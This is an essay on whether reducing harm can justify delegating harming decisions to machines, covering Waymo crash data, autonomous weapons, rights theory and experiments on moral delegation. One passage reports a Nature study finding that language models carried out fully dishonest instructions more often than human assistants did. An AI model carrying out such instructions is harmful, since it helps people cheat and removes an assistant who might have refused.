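# Can Reducing Harm Justify Letting AI Decide Whom to Harm?

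## What does it mean to let a machine decide whom to harm, and why is it a moral problem?

Autonomised harming occurs when an algorithm decides whether to harm someone and whom, with no human making that decision at the time. Examples include a self-driving car that avoids a lorry by steering into a cyclist, and a weapon that selects a person and fires without an operator's approval. The philosopher Linda Eggert proposed the term for these two kinds of machines in *Autonomised harming* (2023). Software that sets prison sentences raises much the same issue, since imprisonment is also a harm.

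The usual argument for letting machines make such decisions is the harm-reduction argument, which says that delegation is permissible, or even required, because it lowers the total harm done. Machines may do less damage than people because software does not get drunk or fall asleep at the wheel, and a weapon that aims more precisely may spare civilians. The argument has obvious force, but it settles the matter only if the amount of harm is all that counts morally, and many philosophers think it is not.

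### What the machine decides

An algorithm "decides" whom to harm, in the sense used here, when its output determines who gets hurt and no person has already made that choice. Suppose an officer releases an armed drone over a valley, where its software compares camera images with a stored profile of enemy fighters and fires on a match. The officer decided to release the drone, but she did not choose the man it fires on, and she may have had no way to predict that the software would select him. By contrast, a drone pilot who watches a screen in one country and fires on a man in another has chosen the victim himself, despite the distance. An officer who types in a missile's target coordinates has also chosen the target, even if the missile steers itself there.

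Eggert therefore uses "autonomy" in a thin sense, to mean a significant degree of independence from human agency that results from an earlier human decision. She does not mean autonomy in Immanuel Kant's sense, which is acting out of respect for one's moral duties. Independence from human agency comes in degrees, since a car may brake without the driver but leave the steering to her. Eggert considers only narrow AI, meaning systems for one specified task, such as recognising hostile targets. She sets aside artificial general intelligence, which might do a wide range of cognitive work, and the question of machine consciousness.

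Much of the public argument about self-driving cars concerns whether to program them to protect their passengers or to minimise deaths when a crash is unavoidable. The question is difficult. As Eggert points out, a driver may ordinarily put her own life ahead of strangers' lives, and morality does not require her to die to save five others. But a government has to regard its citizens' lives as equally valuable, so perhaps it must forbid cars that favour their passengers.

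But answering every question of that sort would not settle whether to hand the decision to a machine at all. A flawless set of rules for sentencing burglars does not show that software should sentence them. The programming does matter somewhat to whether delegation is justified, since pedestrians would have good reason to object to a car that always saved its passenger at their expense. Still, the legislators, manufacturers and commanders who delegate the decision need a justification for doing so, even if the engineers have programmed the machine perfectly.

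### An invented town

In a hypothetical town of 1,000,000 people, 100 people die on the roads each year when humans drive. In 70 of these deaths, a driver is to blame, perhaps because he was drunk or reading a message at speed. The town then replaces all human-driven cars with self-driving ones, and deaths fall to 40 a year. No one is to blame for any of these 40 deaths, because the engineers were careful and the regulator did its tests.

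So 60 fewer people die each year. But only ten of the 40 who do die would also have died under human driving, and the other 30 would have lived.

| Deaths per year | Human driving | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 100 | 40 |
| Deaths with a culpable person behind them | 70 | 0 |
| People who would have died under either system | 10 | 10 |
| People who die under this system only | 90 | 30 |

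The change spares 90 people, but 30 others die who would have lived. No real town could list their names, so the example stipulates them, but the pattern is realistic enough. Eggert remarks that self-driving cars may save people whom drunk or tired drivers would have killed, and may kill others who would have walked past the same spot unharmed.

### Outcomes and other reasons

For a consequentialist who wants as few deaths as possible, the town is an easy case. Consequentialism about acts is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates this with promises. According to the classic utilitarians, breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on other people, and having made the promise carries no moral weight of its own. Someone who thinks the promise itself matters believes in a non-consequentialist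 reason, which is a moral reason that does not rest only on how good or bad the outcome is.

Consequentialists can disagree about which outcomes are bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who sets speed limits. She might count deaths or, since everyone dies eventually, the years of life lost to accidents. If the 90 people spared in the town were mostly in their eighties and the 30 new victims mostly children, the human drivers might well do less harm measured in lost years. The harm-reduction argument therefore needs an account of what harm is before anyone can say that a policy reduces it. For the town example, counting deaths is good enough.

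Rights are the main source of non-consequentialist reasons in this debate. These rights are claims, and every claim gives someone else a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the example of an employee's claim to her wages, which means that her employer has a duty to pay her. Some claims bind everyone. In another of the entry's examples, a child's right against abuse gives every other person a duty not to abuse the child, regardless of any contract or promise. Judith Jarvis Thomson illustrates how much follows from having a claim in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). If Ann has a right that Ben not break her nose, then, other things being equal, Ben ought not to break it, Ann may defend herself if he tries, and he ought to pay her medical costs if he succeeds.

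Rights also limit what people may do to bring about a better overall outcome. In a case known as Transplant, five people in a hospital will die unless they get new organs, and their surgeon could save them all by killing a healthy patient and giving them his organs. If the killing has no further effects, a consequentialist has to accept that the surgeon is morally required to kill the healthy patient. Those who reject this conclusion believe in a constraint, which is a moral bar on doing something to a person even when doing it would prevent more harm overall.

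Philosophers disagree about how firm such a bar is. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast Roman Catholic moral theology, which has traditionally ruled out ever intentionally killing an innocent person, with the view that one may break a constraint if that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. A constraint can forbid a killing even when it would prevent further killings. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes a choice in which killing one innocent person is the only way to stop other people from intentionally killing many more. A consequentialist agrees that such killings are bad and therefore wants as few of them as possible, so he may have to kill the one person himself.

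Consequentialists can therefore care about rights, by counting rights violations as bad outcomes and trying to minimise them. In the town, someone who reasoned this way might favour the cars even more strongly than someone who counts only deaths, because culpable killings fall from 70 to none. But a consequentialist of this kind could not accept that a right may forbid an act that leads to fewer violations overall.

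### When harming someone is permissible

Most rights can be outweighed. Suppose that a child will die without a certain drug, and the only dose within reach belongs to a neighbour who can't be contacted. Taking the drug goes against the neighbour's right, but it does not seem wrong. Philosophers say that the person who takes it infringes the right. She would violate the right if she took the drug without sufficient justification, for instance to sell it. Some philosophers reject this distinction. They define a right as the entitlement that remains after all the considerations have been weighed, so on their view the neighbour had no right to the drug that night. This makes it harder to explain why he should get a replacement.

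Infringing a right is often justified on the grounds that it prevents much greater harm to others. This is called a lesser-evil justification. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one workman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) emphasises that the workman keeps his right throughout. That is why the good achieved must be substantially greater than the harm, and why many people think somebody owes compensation for his death. Killing one person to save another person's life and a third person's leg would be a net gain, but too small a gain to count as a lesser evil. *The Limits of Self-Defense* applies the same test to a person under attack whose only defence would kill an innocent bystander as a side effect. The defence is disproportionate because the bystander's death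 is presumably not substantially less bad than the victim's.

No such justification is necessary if the person is liable to the harm, meaning that he has lost his right against it through his own conduct. A man who tries to murder a rival out of jealousy is liable to the defensive force that stops him. He has no complaint and no claim to compensation, and he may not fight back. Less extreme conduct is harder to judge. In one standard test case, a careful driver in a well-kept car loses control through no fault of her own and will kill a pedestrian unless the pedestrian blows up the car with a grenade. If only blameworthy people can be liable, the driver is not. Jeff McMahan argues that she is liable because she knew that driving is risky and chose to drive. Jonathan Quong disagrees. He argues that, given the benefits of letting people drive prudently, nobody has a right that others refrain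 from it, so the driver threatens no right and keeps her own. All three positions tie liability to posing a threat. A cyclist on her way to work threatens nobody, so a self-driving car that kills her kills someone who had her full rights. But some of the people an autonomous weapon fires at may be liable, for example because they are unjustly attacking others.

Many moral reasons are weaker than a constraint. A pro tanto reason has real weight, but other reasons can outweigh it. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a pro tanto reason to go. The need to help an injured stranger outweighs it, but the friend can still expect an apology.

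Reasons not to harm someone also differ in whether they concern the person who acts or the person harmed. Most people find it worse to push a man off a footbridge, so that his body stops the trolley, than to divert the trolley onto a side track. One explanation is agent-centred, based on what the act involves for the person who does it: whoever pushes the man intends to harm him as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) connects this view with the idea that each person must keep his or her own moral house in order. The other explanation is patient-centred, based on the man's claim that nobody use his body to stop the trolley. If a machine pushes him, the agent-centred explanation is in some doubt, because the machine may not be the right kind of agent, but the man still has the same claim.

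### Before and after the harm

People can judge a policy that spreads risk over a whole population very differently before and after they know its outcomes. An ex ante justification appeals to each person's prospects beforehand, while an ex post justification appeals to what happens to each person in the end. If everyone in the town runs the same risk, the cars cut each resident's yearly chance of dying on the road from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000, improving everyone's prospects. But by the end of the year, 30 people have died who would otherwise be alive, and they have not benefited from their improved prospects.

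The two terms come up mostly in discussions of contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that right actions are those people could justify to one another on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Some philosophers don't think we have to choose between the two approaches. Jussi Suikkanen proposes a version of contractualism that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they face, while Steuwer finds the usual opposition between prospects and outcomes unhelpful.

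### Two reasons against delegation

Eggert asks what matters in delegating such decisions to machines, besides the good and harm the machines may do. Most of her questions are about which moral principles apply to these machines at all, and she aims to set out the problems rather than solve them. Her general outlook is pluralist, in that she thinks rights and fairness are important as well as consequences. In an interview for *Community Perspective*, published by Schmidt Sciences, the organisation behind her research fellowship, she objected to the assumption, popular in Silicon Valley, that the best consequences are what matters most.

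She offers two reasons against autonomised harming. First, current machines lack moral receptiveness, which is the capacity to perceive moral features, reason about them and care about getting the decision right, and people may owe it to one another not to entrust moral decisions to anything that lacks it. The second reason concerns rectification, which means putting a wrong right through compensation, apology, blame or punishment. Some of these remedies require a responsible wrongdoer, but a machine's decision may leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly hold any person or machine morally responsible.

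Both reasons are pro tanto, so a large enough reduction in harm could in principle outweigh them. Eggert does not say how large it would have to be. She asks whether we should prefer a world with more harm, where the guilty face punishment and victims receive compensation, to one with less harm and no accountability, but she leaves the question open. The town faces roughly this choice. With human drivers, someone can be put on trial for 70 of the 100 deaths, while with self-driving cars, no one can be put on trial for any of the 40.

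## Does delegation in fact reduce total harm?

The harm-reduction argument works only if machines cause less harm than the people they replace. There is now good evidence that one company's driverless taxis cause fewer injuries than human drivers do. There is almost no evidence either way for autonomous weapons.

### Driverless taxis

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company uses police records to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, leaving out freeways. On this estimate, its cars had 55 fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, a reduction of 95 per cent (about three crashes instead of 58). Crashes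 that injured anyone at all were 82 per cent less frequent. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and includes injuries to people outside its cars as well as to passengers.

Waymo has a commercial interest in these numbers, but its method has passed peer review. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Waymo reports a 79 per cent reduction in injury crashes over that distance, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The company also publishes its list of crashes, so outsiders can redo the calculations.

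The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit backed by the insurance industry, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). The main difficulty was that the two groups report crashes so differently. Until 2025, driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact to the regulator, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, whereas human drivers never report around half of their crashes.

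So the three researchers read the written accounts of 736 incidents, from Waymo and other companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that only 22 per cent would have been reported. Waymo's cars in driverless operation had 64 of those crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 60 to 75. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" as reportable, which raises the cars' crash rate. Their paper is a preprint submitted to a journal.

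| Study | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Any injury | 79% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 68% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

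The same cars and many of the same miles appear in every row, so the samples are not independent. But two teams with different methods and interests got similar results for injuries.

Waymo says, however, that it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or roughly one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would include about one fatal crash. Its cars had none in that period, but human drivers covering the same distance would also have had none about a third of the time by chance. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is still only about six, so one or two more or fewer would change the estimate a great deal.

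It would be surprising if serious injuries fell by 95 per cent and deaths did not fall at all. Waymo's researchers also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is some evidence, but it comes from the company's own simulation. The drop from 100 deaths to 40 in the town example is still an assumption, and no driverless fleet has yet demonstrated a comparable reduction.

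The results also apply only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that no other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate other companies' crash rates. An Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped its driverless operations in October 2023. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage, so the published evidence may well come from the safest fleet.

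### Safer than which drivers?

Any percentage of this kind depends on which human drivers the researchers pick for the comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put the figure at 1.27. Both figures could be right, because they were calculated differently. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous for everyone, and it adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area and made no such allowance. Waymo's cars have 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the company's figures and 76 per cent fewer on the institute's. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, though, the institute found a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco and no improvement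 in Austin, where the cars had driven very few miles.

Some differences between Waymo's driving and human driving are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Slow roads may partly explain why so few of Waymo's crashes caused injury. The researchers could not correct for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit.

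The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues note that an average that includes them measures how people actually drive rather than how well they could, and that a lower crash rate than theirs does not make a driverless car "safe". Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes the same complaint more bluntly, describing "safer than humans" as "an unlivable standard".

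The choice can reverse the result. In the town, culpable drivers cause 70 of the 100 deaths under human driving. Suppose the town stopped all culpable driving with alcohol locks in every car and devices that disable phones, and this prevented all 70 deaths. Then 30 people would die each year, fewer than the 40 who die under self-driving cars. The cars would reduce harm compared with the town's present drivers but increase it compared with the same drivers sober and paying attention.

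The relevant comparison depends on what would otherwise happen. If the town has no realistic way to make people drive soberly, comparing robotaxis with sober drivers is no use. Waymo defends comparing its cars with average drivers on these grounds, saying that it wants to measure the cars' effect on the status quo. It also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But a government that has neglected cheaper measures can't claim that driverless cars were the only way to save those lives. Waymo answers that society can have both driverless cars and other safety measures. The alcohol locks would indeed not stop anyone from running robotaxis, though they would leave fewer deaths for robotaxis to prevent, which would weaken the harm-reduction argument.

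Little direct evidence shows how the cars compare with good drivers. Waymo tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but it cannot turn this into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. As a partial substitute, the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than owners of recent cars, who make fewer claims than drivers in general. But recent cars have better safety equipment, which may explain why their owners make fewer claims, and those owners may be no more sober than other drivers.

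Even for a single crash, whether the car did well can depend on which driver it is compared with. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that, according to Waymo, the car braked from 17 miles per hour to 6 before the impact, and a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. If Waymo's estimate is right, the car reacted better than a good driver would have.

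But a good driver might already have been going more slowly, because there were children nearby, a crossing guard on duty and cars double-parked along the street. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution for a school zone at drop-off time, according to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*. A comparison of reaction times that begins when the child appears cannot show whether the car was cautious enough before then.

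### One fault in every car

Bad human drivers make their mistakes independently, so one driver running a red light doesn't make another more likely to fall asleep at the wheel. But every car in a driverless fleet may run the same software, so a single fault can turn up in thousands of cars at once.

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a fairly mild example. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA began an investigation in October 2025, after a video showed a Waymo car driving round a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo then issued a software recall. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator has since opened a further inquiry into whether the fix worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the software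 update. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

At least one of these incidents had a human cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped correctly for a bus, then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car passed the bus, as did five other vehicles. So cars in a fleet can share errors from support staff as well as from software, and people are partly responsible for some decisions that seem to be made by the machine alone.

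Shared software also has an advantage, because a company that finds a fault can correct it in every car, whereas no one can improve every human driver's judgement. But past crash rates give little indication of the risk of a new fault that affects every car on the same day. This is because Waymo calculates the uncertainty in its crash rates with a standard model for rare events, which assumes that crashes are independent, and pools miles from many versions of its software. The town's self-driving cars might kill 40 people a year for a decade, which would look excellent on average, and then kill 40 in a week after a bad update.

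### More journeys

Crash rates are usually given per mile, but total harm also depends on how many miles people travel. If driverless taxis are cheap and convenient, people may take more trips. In the town, the cars cause 60 per cent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. If residents responded by travelling two and a half times as far, 100 people would die each year, just as before.

When a robotaxi with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile replaces a human-driven car, it would have to drive about five and a half miles for every mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. Waymo miscalculates this threshold, arguing that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised overall driving by more than 80 per cent. It considers that unrealistic, and the correct figure makes an increase even less likely. But when someone takes a robotaxi instead of a train, or makes a trip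 she would otherwise have skipped, the robotaxi replaces no human driving, and the trip adds some risk to the roads however good the software is. The overall effect therefore depends on what robotaxi trips replace. Waymo cites several studies which found that shared driverless cars could greatly reduce traffic, while Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could shrink the safety benefit or even reverse it.

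Robotaxis drive some of the extra miles empty, on the way to their next customers, and 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved cars with no occupants. This makes the injury figures look better, since an empty car has no passengers to injure. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81 per cent damaged only property, compared with 55 per cent of the crashes with occupied ones. One could count this as a real benefit, because fewer people are in danger. But empty cars do not explain most of Waymo's results. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes.

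### Weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case that autonomous weapons would spare civilians, in a book and several papers from around 2009. He argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. It would not act out of anger or to avenge dead friends. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and report crimes by the soldiers alongside it. Arkin compared this hypothetical robot with real soldiers, citing a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

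Arkin offered this as a hypothesis and a research programme, and did not claim that any existing robot could do these things. The comparison also sets a machine at its best against people at something like their worst, which is the reverse of the comparison that critics of robotaxis want.

The wars since then have not tested his hypothesis. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones that could attack without a link to an operator, but gave no death toll. Much more is known about software that recommends targets to human officers. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the army used in Gaza. They said the software marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and an officer might spend 20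 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using a system that identifies terrorists, and said its software only helps analysts, who have to check each target themselves.

This was not strictly autonomised harming, because a person approved each strike, although 20 seconds is little time to make an independent decision. The reports also don't show whether the software increased civilian deaths. The same officers said that commanders had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. People set that limit, and just as many civilians might have died under it if analysts had drawn up the list by hand.

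To test Arkin's claim properly, researchers would need an independent count of the attacks that machines and people had each carried out against similar targets in similar places, and of the civilians killed in each set of attacks. There appears to be no public study of this kind for any war. Armed forces rarely publish such records, and even complete ones would be harder to interpret than crash reports, because an enemy who learns how a weapon recognises its targets will try to fool it. For now, the claim that autonomous weapons reduce civilian harm is a prediction that may turn out to be true.

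More precise weapons might also lead to more attacks. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020) observes that technologies always make some uses easier and therefore more frequent. Suppose that an army carries out 100 strikes, each of which kills two civilians. It then buys a weapon that kills only one civilian per strike and, because each strike now seems easier to justify, carries out 300. Civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300, even though each strike kills half as many. A similar increase in volume has already happened in target selection. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had then produced 100 in a day.

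The same might apply to the decision to go to war at all, if leaders expect few casualties among their own soldiers and foreign civilians. Nobody has good data on this. A fair estimate of total harm would have to include any additional wars and any wars the weapons deterred.

### What delegation does to the people who delegate

Several experiments suggest that people behave differently when they hand a decision to a machine than when they act themselves, a difference that the comparison so far does not account for.

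Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave participants a choice between two real donations. By default, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants could switch to a $7 donation that would give vitamin A supplements to seven children. They could also leave the decision to an AI or to another participant, depending on their assigned group. The choice did not affect their pay, and the researchers carried out the donation for one participant in ten. The two experiments had 5,639 participants in total, mostly students in Karlsruhe in the first and larger samples representative of Germany and the United States in the second.

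In the first experiment, 17 per cent of participants delegated the decision when they could give it to an AI, compared with 6.75 per cent when they could give it to another person. In the second, the figures were 27.8 and 18.32 per cent. This is surprising, because most people in earlier surveys said they did not want machines to make moral decisions. People seem to mind less when they would otherwise have to decide themselves.

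The second experiment also tested why people delegate to AI. For some participants the donation was real, and for others the choice was hypothetical. Participants who could delegate to an AI did so more often when the donation was real (29.74 against 25.92 per cent), while those who could delegate to another person did so less often. Those who could delegate to an AI also rated AI's ability to make moral decisions more highly when the donation was real, at 2.81 on a five-point scale compared with 2.63. Among those who could delegate only to a person, the ratings of AI were the same in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people persuade themselves to trust AI when they want to avoid making a real decision. The effect is small, but the researchers assigned participants to the groups at random, so it is unlikely to reflect opinions that participants already held.

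People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, especially if they delegated to the AI. This evidence is weaker, because people who already feel less responsible may be more willing to delegate.

In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision. They had no grounds for thinking so, because the researchers had told them nothing about the system's quality. It was a neural network trained to imitate participants who had made the choice themselves. The harm-reduction argument depends on someone honestly judging that a machine will do less harm. A commander or judge who would rather not make a terrible decision has a motive to overestimate the machine, and the less anyone has measured its performance, the easier that is.

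The participants in that study could gain only relief from delegating. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) tested people with money at stake, using a dictator game in which one person divides $10 between herself and a stranger who has no say. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the decision, and it would then carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, yet about 35 per cent chose to do it, and they gave significantly less money than the others.

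Tontrup and Sprigman found that more generous participants, who would normally have given more, were significantly more likely than selfish ones to involve ChatGPT. To separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of putting a computer between the two people, the researchers included a control condition in which an ordinary computer program followed the same procedure. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. These findings suggest that some people use an AI to feel more comfortable acting selfishly.

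In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated more when they delegated to a machine. Participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the number themselves, and about 75 per cent were when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting it. At most 16 per cent were honest when they only set the machine's general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them cheat without telling the machine to lie. Köbis and his colleagues also found that language models carried out fully dishonest instructions more often than human assistants did, so delegation can remove a person who might have refused.

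These experiments involved a few dollars in a laboratory and no physical harm, so their results may not carry over to road deaths or air strikes. The experiments also do not undermine Waymo's crash figures, which already include any effect delegation has had on Waymo's engineers and managers. They are more worrying where the person who delegates also chooses how the machine behaves and gains from a harmful choice. For example, a privately owned self-driving car might have a setting that runs from "cautious" to "quick". An owner who would never cut in front of a cyclist herself could choose "quick" every morning without thinking about cyclists.

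## Is it enough that delegation lowers everyone's risk?

In its simplest form, the harm-reduction argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Handing certain decisions to machines would lower the total amount of harm.
2. If one option would do less total harm than the alternatives, it is permissible to choose it.
3. So it is permissible to hand those decisions to machines.

A stronger version of the argument concludes that delegation is required, not just permissible. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) argue that, under certain conditions, driving an ordinary car instead of riding in a self-driving one would be wrong in the same way as driving drunk. A government could then ban the sale of new ordinary cars, for much the same reasons people give for compulsory vaccination.

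Even if the machines reduce total harm, the second premise is doubtful. Most people reject it in Transplant, where it would imply that the surgeon may kill his healthy patient. One explanation is that no single person suffers the total harm. Each of the 30 people who die only because of the town's self-driving cars loses their only life, and isn't compensated by a stranger's survival. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. They usually raise it against utilitarians, who weigh one person's loss against another's gain the way someone might weigh an hour at the dentist against a month of their own toothache.

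Defenders of delegation can restate the argument without adding up harms across people:

1. Handing these decisions to machines lowers each affected person's risk of harm.
2. If a policy lowers a person's own risk, that is enough to justify it to her.
3. A policy that officials can justify to each person is permissible.
4. So it is permissible to hand those decisions to machines.

This is an ex ante justification. In January, the town council can truthfully tell every resident, including the 30 people the cars will kill, that the cars are in their interest because they cut each resident's yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000.

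### Robots in a just war

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) defends autonomous weapons in this way. Earlier defenders such as Arkin relied on the number of lives saved. But just war theory, the main philosophical tradition on when and how armies may fight, does not treat total welfare as decisive, so Simpson and Müller ask instead whether the weapons distribute risk fairly.

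Delegation may not lower everyone's risk. Suppose that country B sends robots to fight country A. B's soldiers are now safe at home, but A's civilians face a new danger, because a robot may mistake them for fighters. The civilians never agreed to this and seem to gain nothing from it. To show what would be wrong with this, Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying. Lenman compares two policies, E and F, and Simpson and Müller add two more, G and H.

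| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | No risk for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die to make everyone else safer. Lenman concludes that people who impose risks must aim their precautions at the safety of each person affected, and may not simply minimise the risk to the whole population.

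Simpson and Müller accept this, but deny that the robots resemble policy F. If B did not send robots, it would send soldiers, who also kill civilians. So the robots make a civilian safer if a force that includes them is less likely to kill her unjustly than an all-human force would be. They compare the robots to a dam built above a valley that often floods. The dam might collapse, which is a new danger, but the villagers still benefit if a collapse is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

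In that case the robots resemble policy G. Everyone gains, though B's soldiers gain more than A's civilians do. Policy H would be fairer, and Simpson and Müller think it would be obligatory if it were available. It isn't, because robots unavoidably leave some risk with the civilians and none with the soldiers who stay at home. Simpson and Müller argue that it would be absurd to reject G merely because it is unequal, since the same reasoning would forbid rescuing some people from a massacre when not everyone can be rescued.

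Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions for using such weapons. The weapons must pose less risk to civilians than human armies do, and the risk must be as low as technologically feasible. An army may not raise the risk to foreign civilians to protect its own soldiers. They don't claim that meeting these conditions is enough to make the weapons permissible, and they acknowledge that the weapons may make going to war too easy.

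That last possibility is a bigger problem for their argument than they suggest, because r1 assumes the war would happen anyway. If B would have stayed at peace without robots, A's civilians would have faced no risk from B, and the robots only increase their risk.

Some people's risk can also rise even when the average falls. Simpson and Müller imagine robots patrolling territory held by the Islamic State and attacking only pick-up trucks with heavy guns mounted on them. A builder who carries scaffolding poles on his pick-up might be in more danger from such a robot than from a human soldier, even if civilians are safer on average. If the justification is meant to apply to each civilian, it has to apply to him as well.

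### Programming a machine to do what a person may not

In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) use ex ante reasoning to argue that it can be permissible to program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a human to do in the same situation.

Francis and Karhu argue against what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which holds that people may program a machine to act in a certain way in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to act that way there. If the thesis were true, an engineer who wanted to know how a self-driving car should behave in a collision could ask how an impartial person should steer it. But programming a car to brake for pedestrians differs from braking because it gives the car a disposition, which may never come into play or may do so 50 times. Francis and Karhu think there can be good reasons to create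 a disposition that are not reasons to perform the act itself.

One such reason is deterrence. Imagine a police department publicly replaces its hostage negotiators with robots that immediately use lethal force in any hostage situation, predictably killing both hostages and kidnappers. Potential kidnappers now expect to die, so in all likelihood nobody takes hostages and the robots never fire. Francis and Karhu think programming the robots this way may well be permissible, although it would be wrong for a human operator to order the same attack on real hostages.

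The example depends on kidnappers who know the policy and respond sensibly, and on robots that never mistake a family quarrel for a kidnapping. Real police could not count on either. The example also has little to do with road deaths, since self-driving cars don't protect cyclists by threatening them with harm.

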